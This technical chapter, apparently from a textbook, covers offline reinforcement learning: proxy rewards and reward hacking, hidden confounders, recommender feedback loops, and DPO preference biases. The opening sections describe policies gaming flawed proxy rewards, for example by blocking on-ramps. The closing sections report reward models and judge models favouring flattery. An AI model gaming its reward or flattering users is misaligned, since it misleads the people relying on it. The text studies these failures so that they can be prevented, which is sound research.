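A measurable stand-in for the true reward is a proxy reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a good one by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy β, which in offline RL would be the behavior policy. A reward R̃ is an *r*-correlated proxy for the true reward R if

r = average over β's steps of [(R̃ − J(β, R̃)) / σ̃] × [(R − J(β, R)) / σ]

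is greater than 0. J(β, R) is the average reward per step under β, with later steps discounted, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The reversed rewards of the previous section are not proxies in this sense, because their correlation with the true reward is −1.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy π that someone has optimized for R̃ does worse than the base policy under the true reward:

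J(π, R) < J(β, R)

In one simulation, a policy controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers to shorten commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The policy that maximizes average speed parks its cars on the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, but the drivers stuck behind the parked cars never get to work. Human drivers almost never do this, so no one could detect the problem from their driving data.

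An invented log of 10,000 warehouse deliveries shows how small the flaw in the labels can be. Each delivery involves one choice of route. On the ramp, a scanner registers the box just before it falls off the robot:

| Route | Deliveries in the log | True reward | Reward label |
|---|---|---|---|
| outer aisle | 9,590 | 5 | 5 |
| center aisle | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| ramp | 10 | −10 | 10 |

The labels are correct for 99.9% of the deliveries. The average error is 0.02 points, or 0.11% of the range between the best and worst true rewards, and the labels have a correlation of 0.59 with the true reward. But a policy that maximizes the label always takes the ramp, the worst possible choice. This is not extrapolation error, because the log includes deliveries that took the ramp and the algorithm estimates their label correctly.

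Staying close to the behavior policy helps only if the constraint is strong enough. The KL-constrained policy gives these results:

| Policy | Takes the ramp | Average label | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| behavior policy | 0.1% | 5.13 | 5.11 |
| τ = 2 | 1.1% | 5.52 | 5.31 |
| τ = 1 | 7.8% | 6.65 | 5.10 |
| τ = 0.5 | 56% | 9.05 | −2.21 |

The average label rises with each row of the table, but the true reward rises at first and then collapses. Someone who sees only the labels cannot tell when the collapse begins.

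In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this combination of low error on the data and a bad policy an error-regret mismatch. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and error as a fraction of the true reward's range. A data distribution D is safe for an error ε and a regret L if, whenever a reward function has an average error of at most ε on D, every policy that is optimal for it has a regret below L.

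Their first theorem is encouraging. If D gives every state-action pair some probability, there is always an ε small enough to make it safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (lowest probability of any pair) × L

and this bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. In the warehouse example, the discount and the two ranges cancel out. Keeping regret below 0.1 then requires an average error below 0.707 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.007% of the reward range. In a realistic task, with far more states and actions, the rarest pair has a much lower probability, and the required accuracy is out of reach.

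The other results fix ε in advance:

- D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and all the state-action pairs it visits have a combined probability below ε. A reward function can then be wrong about all of those pairs at almost no cost in average error.
- If there are at least 1/ε such bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair, every data distribution is unsafe. With ε = 1% and 100 bad policies, at least one of them must have a combined probability of 1% or less.
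- Penalizing departures from a reference policy does not remove the problem. For any fixed penalty weight, D is still unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to the pairs that a worst-case policy visits.

With a penalty, a small enough error ensures that the learned policy beats the reference policy, provided that D covers every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalized true reward.

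These theorems cover the worst case, so a single bad reward function makes a distribution unsafe even if no real training method would produce it. Fluri and colleagues leave open how often practical methods produce one. But in hand-written rewards, such errors can arise by accident, for example when a scanner is in the wrong place.

### Limiting how far the policy departs from the log

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy under the true reward:

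(J(π, R) − J(β, R)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(J(π, R̃) − J(β, R̃)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The bound applies only if π never visits a state-action pair that β never visits. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the two policies' occupancy measures differ, meaning how often each policy visits each state-action pair:

χ² = average over π's steps of (μ_π(s, a) / μ_β(s, a) − 1)

In the warehouse example, always taking the center aisle raises the average label by 4.7 standard deviations, and χ² is 24. The bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 1.3 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 3.8. Always taking the ramp raises the label by 8.0 standard deviations, but χ² is 999 and the bound is −29.6, so it does not rule out a loss. The actual loss is 19.9.

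This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²), so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. This penalty rises much faster for rare behavior than the KL penalty on actions that many offline algorithms use. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, that step adds 999 to the average in χ² but only log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the average in KL. The χ² penalty also covers states, not just actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a bound like theirs.

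They trained policies on flawed proxies in several simulators. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and in the glucose task it measured the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot could earn the proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the true reward, as the median of five training runs:

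| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

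The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks, but in the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth of the improvement that the true reward made possible. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the penalty strength for each method, which someone with only a proxy cannot do. All the training was online, and they leave offline algorithms to future work. An offline algorithm would also have to estimate from the log which states the new policy will reach.

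Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy. With both rewards rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the policy maximizes

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

where G is its average proxy reward. Subtracting G² removes the part of the divergence that the gain in proxy reward already explains. For the center aisle, this gives a guaranteed improvement of 1.8 standard deviations instead of 1.3. For the ramp it gives −19.9, which is exactly the true loss.

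In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the robust policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' method did worse partly because of its implementation. It estimates χ² with a neural network, and training that network longer made the policies visit fewer state-action pairs that the base policy never visited. The worst-case reward for such pairs has no lower limit, so Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories containing them from the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.

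A variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This gave better results when the list of features was right, but the advantage shrank when the list omitted a feature of the true reward. Both versions still need a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it.

### Specifying a reward over old data

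A random sample of logged steps can miss the cases where the labels are wrong, so it is unwise to remove the constraint just because the labels passed a random check. Suppose people score such a sample, and *r* is estimated by comparing their scores with the labels. In the ramp example, a sample of 500 deliveries has a 61% chance of containing no ramp. If it contains none, the labels look perfect, the estimated correlation is 1, and the formula for λ gives a penalty of 0.

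Reviewers can choose a better sample by starting from what the learned policy does. With τ = 0.5, it takes the ramp about 560 times as often as the behavior policy did, so they should look at the logged ramp deliveries first. There are only ten, and checking one would be enough to reveal the fallen box. This method requires no new interaction, but it works only for behavior that the log contains and for outcomes that reviewers can still reconstruct, whether from the log or from what they know.

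A designer can find some reward errors before training by adding up the step-by-step labels along a loop that returns to its starting state. If the total is positive, an agent can accumulate reward by going in circles, as with the bicycle and the lactate term. A bonus meant only to speed up learning should be a difference of potentials, with the potential set to 0 at true endings but not where the recording merely stopped. At such a cutoff, the algorithm should use the estimated value of the last state in place of the unrecorded future rewards.

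It also helps to store the raw measurements alongside the computed reward. If the sepsis records contained only the organ-failure reward, nobody could recompute it with a smaller weight on lactate, because each label combines the changes in lactate and SOFA into one number. With SOFA scores, lactate levels and outcomes stored separately, a researcher can train on several defensible rewards and find the treatment decisions on which the resulting policies differ. Clinicians can then review those decisions before anyone chooses a reward.

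## Causes and outcomes that the log does not record

Storing raw measurements does not help with factors that nobody measured. Much of what doctors learn by looking at patients and talking to them, for example, never reaches the record. If such a factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, it is an unobserved confounder, and it can make a good treatment look harmful. Outcomes can also be missing, as when a video site's log contains no reactions to videos that the site never showed.

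### A treatment that looks harmful

In an invented log of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones:

| Patients | Number | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| severe, treated | 450 | 60% |
| severe, untreated | 50 | 40% |
| mild, treated | 50 | 95% |
| mild, untreated | 450 | 90% |

Treatment helps both groups. But if the log does not record severity, it shows only that 63.5% of treated patients survived and 85% of untreated ones. An offline RL algorithm trained on this log will learn to treat no one:

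| Policy | Survival |
|---|---|
| treat everyone | 77.5% |
| the doctors' own decisions | 74.25% |
| behavior cloning without severity | 71.25% |
| treat no one | 65% |

Behavior cloning also does worse than the doctors it copies. It treats half the patients, as they did, but cannot tell which half.

The reward in this log is correct, and each action has 500 examples. Data on more patients would only make the two misleading percentages more precise. Pessimism about rare actions would not help either, because the doctors chose both actions equally often.

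Gaps like this are common in real logs. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) describes a diabetes model whose state consists of a blood-sugar measure and omits kidney function, which affects both the recommended treatment and the course of the disease.

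Confounding may also be part of why policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, which they attributed to the link between treatment level and mortality.

Sometimes the log omits a change of goal. When doctors move a dying patient to comfort care, they stop trying to prolong life and withdraw treatment. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) warns that a policy may reproduce this withdrawal if nobody adjusts for the missing context. The policy could then withdraw treatment from patients whose doctors would still be trying to save them.

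### Observing an action and choosing it

A confounded Markov decision process adds an unrecorded factor *u* to the usual model. At each step:

1. The environment draws *u*.
2. The behavior policy chooses an action from the state and *u*: a = f(s, u).
3. The reward and the next state depend on *s*, *a* and *u*.
4. The log records *s*, *a*, the reward and the next state, but not *u*.

The learned policy sees only *s*. Its actions therefore do not depend on *u*, whereas the logged actions did. In the patient example, *u* is severity. The survival of patients whom doctors chose to treat is

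0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%

because 90% of the treated patients were severe. The survival that would result from treating everyone is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%

because half of all patients are severe. Researchers write the first quantity as P(survival | treated) and the second as P(survival | do(treated)), where "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of *u*. Q-learning averages over the logged examples, so it estimates the first quantity. The two are equal if the log records everything that affected both the action and what followed.

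The size and direction of the error depend on how the behavior policy used the hidden factor. In a walking-robot example from Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, an unstable robot has to match its step to a random disturbance that only the demonstrator can see. One demonstrator always takes the right step and another always takes the wrong one:

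| Source of the estimate | Value of starting unstable | Value of starting stable |
|---|---|---|
| correct model | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| log of the competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| log of the incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |

The first log makes stability look worthless, and the second makes it look harmful. The robot and its rewards are the same in both.

Testing a policy on the same log can hide the problem. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment with a sepsis simulator in which researchers hid glucose levels and diabetes status from the learner. Two standard methods of evaluating a policy from a log overestimated the learned policy's performance, which was poor in the simulator. For one patient, it recommended stopping treatment because all the visible vital signs were normal, although the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

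### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Without further assumptions, the log cannot reveal the effect of a treatment, but an analyst can ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, use the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds of an action:

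1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given *s*) / (odds of the action given *s* and *u*) ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the patient example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 overall, 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so Γ is 9.

For each Γ there is a range of survival rates that fit the log. To estimate what would happen if everyone were treated, each treated patient has to stand in for some untreated ones. Without confounding, each stands in for exactly one. With Γ = 2, the number can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, as long as the total stays at 500. Survival is highest if the 182.5 treated patients who died stand in for as few others as possible, which is 91.25. That makes 273.75 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 72.6% survival. The same reasoning gives the other limits:

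| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 47.6% to 72.6% | 77.5% to 88.8% |
| 3 | 42.3% to 75.7% | 70% to 90% |
| 9 | 35.3% to 79.7% | 47.2% to 91.7% |
| no limit | 31.8% to 81.8% | 42.5% to 92.5% |

At Γ = 2 the ranges do not overlap, so an analyst who considers 2 a generous allowance will confidently recommend the wrong policy. The ranges meet at Γ ≈ 2.4, and above that the analyst can no longer tell from the log which policy is better.

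A worst-case rule picks the policy with the higher lower limit, which in every row is the policy of treating no one. A safer rule changes current practice only if the new policy's lower limit is above what current practice achieves. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar rule, which acts only when the lower limit exceeds a threshold. The doctors' current practice achieves 74.25%, a figure that comes directly from the log and requires no assumption about severity. With Γ = 3, neither policy is guaranteed to beat that figure, so current practice continues. With Γ = 2, however, the lower limit for treating no one is above 74.25%, so even the safer rule stops all treatment.

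The results therefore depend on Γ, which cannot be determined from the log. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest choosing it by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. In lung cancer prevention, for instance, an unrecorded variable is very unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a sepsis application that set Γ between 1.4 and 2.5. The resulting policy relied less on fluids and more on vasopressors, which agrees with earlier clinical meta-analyses.

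Bruns-Smith and Zhou also contrast this kind of caution with the usual pessimism of offline RL, which reflects statistical uncertainty. A larger log reduces that uncertainty, but the ranges in the table would be just as wide with a million patients.

The ranges are wider for longer tasks. Namkoong and colleagues show that if a hidden factor can affect every decision, even slight confounding in each one can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If the probability of each logged action may be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the probability of a sequence of 20 actions may be wrong by a factor of 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.

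Researchers narrow the ranges by restricting which decisions the hidden factor can affect. Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects only one. In their sepsis example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when doctors know things about the patient that nobody has recorded. After that, the care team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every step but assume it is memoryless, meaning that the hidden factor depends on the past only through the current recorded state. An analyst can partly check this assumption by testing whether earlier states help predict the next state when the current state and action are known. If they do, the assumption is in doubt. Adding earlier measurements to the state may fix this, but it will not help with a lasting hidden factor such as a patient's socioeconomic status. In that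 case, Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend collecting better data instead of using their method.

### Proxies and instruments

A proxy variable is a recorded measurement that carries information about a hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of using an index of a patient's other illnesses as a proxy for frailty.

Suppose that nurses in the patient example noted that 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones "looked ill", and that the note did not affect treatment or survival. Adjusting for the note as if it were severity is not enough to correct the estimate. Comparing patients with the same note and then averaging gives 65.9% survival with treatment and 81.6% without, so treatment still looks harmful.

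If the 80% and 20% are known, however, an analyst can recover the correct answer. Among treated patients, 74% have the note. If *p* is the share of severe patients among them, then

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74

so p = 0.9. The same calculation for treated survivors shows that 270 of them were severe. Dividing by the 450 severe patients who received treatment gives a survival rate of 60%, which is correct.

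This works because the note is more common among severe patients. If nurses wrote it for half the patients in each group, *p* would drop out of the equation. If they wrote it for 51% of one group and 49% of the other, finding *p* would mean dividing by 0.02, so a sampling error of 1 percentage point would change *p* by 50 points. Methods based on proxies need a general version of this condition, called completeness, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that analysts cannot verify it from the data. Analysts also rarely know a proxy's error rates, so they have to estimate them from other variables under further assumptions.

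An instrument influences the action and is connected to the outcome only through that action. If two equally skilled doctors differ in how readily they treat, and patients see whichever one is on duty, the duty roster could be an instrument. It is not valid if the doctor who treats more readily also works the shifts when sicker patients arrive.

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) tests this approach on simulated data with 12,000 patients and a single treatment decision. Without confounding, three standard methods agreed with the best policy for about 78% to 93% of patients. With strong confounding, agreement fell to about 57% for one method and around 70% for the others. Methods that used the instrument to calculate bounds stayed stable and close to the best possible worst-case policy. That policy became somewhat worse,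 because the bounds widen as confounding grows. If the instrument is valid, the bounds remain valid however strong the confounding is.

Liao and colleagues combine proxies and instruments from several datasets, so one hospital's records can supply a variable missing from another's. To do this, they must assume that certain causal relationships are the same at both hospitals.

### Learning against the worst case

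It is also possible to learn a policy without limiting the hidden factor at all. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive a lower bound on the value of an action when rewards cannot fall below a known minimum r_min:

Q(s, a) = P(a|s) × [average logged reward + γ × (expected V(s′))] + (1 − P(a|s)) × [r_min + γ × (lowest V of any state)]

P(a|s) is how often the behavior policy took the action in that state, and V(s) is the highest bound among the actions available there. When the behavior policy took the action, the formula uses the logged outcome. When the policy chose another action, the formula assigns the untaken action the lowest reward and the worst next state.

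In the patient example, where survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.635 = 0.3175 for treating and 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for not treating. Both bounds are valid because the correct values, 0.775 for treating and 0.65 for not treating, are higher. But a policy that picks the action with the higher bound treats no one, just like the policy that ignores confounding.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim built this bound into a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and tested it on 12 Atari games. A strong demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learner saw it with parts masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so to a learner that cannot see the opponent, center shots look better than they are.

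The table shows average scores over five training runs of a million steps each. In the last row, 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score:

| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's data | DQN with the causal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
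| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| average of all 12 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The method scored higher than the demonstrator in seven games. In Gopher, the demonstrator followed the gopher through its tunnels. The learner could not see the tunnels, so it waited near the center and moved when the gopher broke through, which worked better than following it.

These gains are large, but they may not all come from handling confounding. The baselines were plain DQNs, which have no protection against overrating actions that the demonstrator rarely took. The causal bound provides that protection, because a low P(a|s) pulls an action's value toward the worst case. The bound also favors actions that the demonstrator took often, and this demonstrator played well. A comparison with CQL would have helped separate these effects.

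The algorithm also kept collecting new moves from the demonstrator instead of training on a fixed log, and it sometimes replaced those moves with random ones. Random moves do not depend on the masked part of the screen, so they weaken the confounding.

With a stronger demonstrator, the average fell to 0.55 of that demonstrator's level. In Boxing, the learner scored −16.9. This demonstrator fought in the right half of the arena, which the mask covered, so the data contained nothing useful about the visible left half. When Li, Zhang and Bareinboim masked the left half instead, the learner scored 100, the maximum.

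There is some separate evidence that ordinary pessimism does not solve the problem. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained a simulated Hopper online without letting it sense the angle of one joint, which the robot that produced the offline data could sense. It performed less than half as well as a Hopper with all its sensors. Adding reward bonuses based on values that CQL had learned from the offline data did not make up for the missing sensor. The experiment did not test a policy that CQL learned.

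### Variables that are logged but unavailable in use

Sometimes a log does contain the confounder, but the policy cannot use it when making decisions. For example, a hospital's records may include a patient's socioeconomic status while the law forbids a treatment program to use it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case.

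The obvious step is to delete the column before training, since the policy cannot use it anyway. But this turns a recorded confounder into an unobserved one. Kim and colleagues keep the column for training and weight each logged decision by

(probability that the new policy takes the action, given the variables available in use) / (probability that the behavior policy took it, given all logged variables)

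Suppose severity is in the patient log but unavailable at the bedside, and the new policy treats everyone. Each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.9, and each treated mild patient gets 1/0.1. The 270 severe and 47.5 mild survivors count as 300 and 475, so the estimated survival rate is 775 in 1,000, or 77.5%. Without the severity column, every treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5, and the estimate is 63.5%. When there are several decisions in a row, the weights for each decision are multiplied together.

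In simulations with 8,000 five-step trajectories, Kim and colleagues compared their weighted method with one that discards the unavailable variables. The two did about equally well without confounding. As confounding increased, the comparison method learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The weighted method stayed close to a policy that could use every variable.

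In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, policies learned with and without the correction had similar value. The variables unavailable to the policies were a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers. Making the subtype available raised the policy's average value by 6.05 (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), while adding any one of the other five variables had almost no effect. Weighting corrects the bias in what a policy learns from the log, but the policy still doesn't have the next patient's subtype. Because the log contains all these variables, a hospital can estimate how much each would improve the policy before deciding which to collect.

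### Items that users never saw

Recommender systems choose which products, songs or articles to show people, and their logs record how people responded. Most possible outcomes are missing, because nobody can click on an article that the system did not display.

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) uses the term exposure bias for the effect of earlier recommendations on user behavior and therefore on the log. Items that the system shows more often get more clicks. The log also depends on which items appear together, because a good article gets fewer clicks next to an excellent one than next to a dull one.

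Position bias arises because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. Suppose 1,000 visitors see a list of five articles. All of them look at the first article, and 10% click on it. Only 250 look at the fifth, and 20% of those click on it. The log then shows 100 clicks for the first article and 50 for the fifth, so the fifth looks half as appealing as the first, even though people who looked at it were twice as likely to click.

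In statistical terms, the rewards are missing not at random: whether a reward is missing depends on the position, and the old policy chose the position. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, show that ordinary estimates then fall short by

(expected reward) × (1 − probability that the user sees the position)

averaged over users and the items that the new policy would show. For the fifth article, this is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, the difference between its true click rate of 20% and the 5% in the log.

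The usual correction divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it, called its propensity. If a quarter of visitors look at the fifth article and it gets 50 clicks, dividing 50 by 0.25 gives 200, the number it would have received if everyone had looked. But small propensities make the result unstable, because if only 1 visitor in 100 looks at a position, each click there counts as 100.

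Takahashi and colleagues tested the correction on simulated logs of 1,000 recommendations, with lists of five items. They corrected both for position and for how often the old policy chose each category of item. When position bias was strongest, correcting for both reduced the mean squared error by about 88.4% compared with correcting for the old policy alone.

That result used a rough propensity, the average share of users who saw each position. The true propensities, which varied from user to user, eliminated the bias but made the estimates vary so much that the overall error was larger. The simulation also assumed that the log records which positions each user saw. Many logs record only clicks, so an article that a user ignored looks the same as one that the user never reached. The method also assumes that the reward depends only on an item's category, which Takahashi and colleagues call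 a considerably strong assumption.

Position weights do not correct for competition between items. Researchers account for it with choice models, which predict how people choose from a given set. These models need a record of everything on display, and their predictions can differ. Krause and Oosterhuis compare two models that both give an item an 11.9% chance of being chosen over one stronger rival. When a second rival is added, one model predicts 9.0% and the other 5.3%, so the preferences inferred from the same clicks depend on the model used.

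Their method learns both the users' preferences and the pattern of competition from the data. On synthetic data, it inferred preferences reliably under different patterns, while existing methods did so only when their assumptions were right. The method still assumes that random influences on a person's choice affect each item independently, which rules out some models in which similar items compete more closely.

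### Retraining on one's own logs

A recommender usually retrains on the clicks that its own recommendations produced, so an early choice can reinforce itself. In an invented example, a news site has two articles. Article A gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it, and article B from 12%. On the first day, an editor who prefers A shows it to 600 of 1,000 visitors and B to the other 400. Each night, the system retrains, and the next day it shows the article with more clicks to 90% of visitors.

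| Round | Shown A | Shown B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, editor's choice | 600 | 400 | 60 | 48 |
| 2, after retraining | 900 | 100 | 90 | 12 |

A's lead grows from 12 clicks to 78, even though nobody's taste has changed and B is the better article. The log now reflects the editor's preference much more strongly than it did on the first day, and the next retraining will keep A ahead of B.

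Propensity weights can stop this. In round 1, dividing each article's clicks by the share of visitors who saw it gives 60/0.6 = 100 for A and 48/0.4 = 120 for B, so the system would have switched to B. The same calculation works in round 2, with 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 12/0.1 = 120 for B. But B's figure now depends on only 100 visitors, so the probability that chance variation in the clicks puts A ahead rises from about 16% in round 1 to about 28% in round 2. If the system had shown A to everyone, B would have had no clicks and a propensity of 0, and weighting could not have produced an estimate for B.

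Researchers have rarely tested bias corrections over several rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and found only 24 that tested a correction in a simulation with retraining or on live users. They cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without model updates. They also cite simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after many rounds. More than half of the 24 studies measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness to items or users.

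A single offline test is a poor substitute because the loop also affects the test data. If the site tests a new system by how well it predicts the clicks from round 2, a system that prefers A will score well, since A received 88% of those clicks.

The site can keep the correction possible by always showing each article to some visitors and recording the probabilities it used. In the example, continuing to show A to 10% of visitors once B is in front loses only about 2 clicks per 1,000 visitors.

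## Language models trained on records made by other models

Like the news site's recommender, a language model often learns from records that an earlier model helped to make. The state is the prompt, including the conversation so far. The action is the response, or a tool call if the model is an agent that can run commands. The reward is a preference for one response over another, or the result of a success check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

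The behavior policy is the model that wrote the responses, along with any instructions it had. These instructions often come in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. Developers may remove this prompt before training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce logged responses, which is behavior cloning. When another model wrote the responses, researchers call this distillation. They call the model that wrote the responses the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

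### Direct preference optimization

A preference dataset contains prompts, two responses to each prompt, and a label showing which response is better. The older approach trains a reward model on these labels, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize the reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the labels.

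The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the KL-constrained policy described earlier, with a reference model in place of the behavior policy:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and π_ref usually the model as it was before preference training. (The DPO literature writes β instead of τ.) Solving for the reward gives

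r(x, y) = τ × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + (a term that depends only on x)

The Bradley–Terry model says that people prefer response y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The term that depends only on x cancels, which leaves the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(τ × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

The DPO loss uses only the prompt, the two responses and the preference label from the dataset. It does not use the reason for the preference or measure how good either response is. If both responses flatter the user, DPO still trains the model to favor the one labeled as preferred.

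The loss also ignores every response outside the pair. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The loss falls because the preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 14.5% of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* lists as an open question how its policies generalize to unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained on an explicit reward model.

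The reference model may constrain the policy less than the formula suggests. If each pair appears once, with one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, whatever the value of τ. Something else, such as stopping training early, then has to limit the policy.

### Tastes in the preference labels

People who label responses may favor features that nobody asked them to reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, and three commercial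 language models acting as judges.

The models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People mostly preferred the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. On flattery, the reward models' choices were close to people's, but the commercial models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Preference labels from the commercial models would therefore favor flattery more than labels from people.

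Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data to find the source of these preferences. When only one of the two responses used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models had apparently amplified slight imbalances in the data, although these correlations do not prove that the imbalances caused the preferences.

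DPO can amplify a slight preference in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that a dataset contains many pairs that differ only in format, that annotators choose the list 65.5% of the time, and that the reference model uses lists half the time. At the minimum of the loss, DPO multiplies the odds of a list by (0.655/0.345)^(1/τ):

| τ | Odds of a list multiplied by | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
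| 1 | 1.9 | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 608 | 99.8% |

At τ = 0.1, a preference that annotators showed about two times in three becomes a nearly universal habit.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding new pairs to the training data, keeping the preferred response unchanged and exaggerating a feature in the rejected one. After further training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favored flattery slightly less than people did and the new pairs widened that gap.

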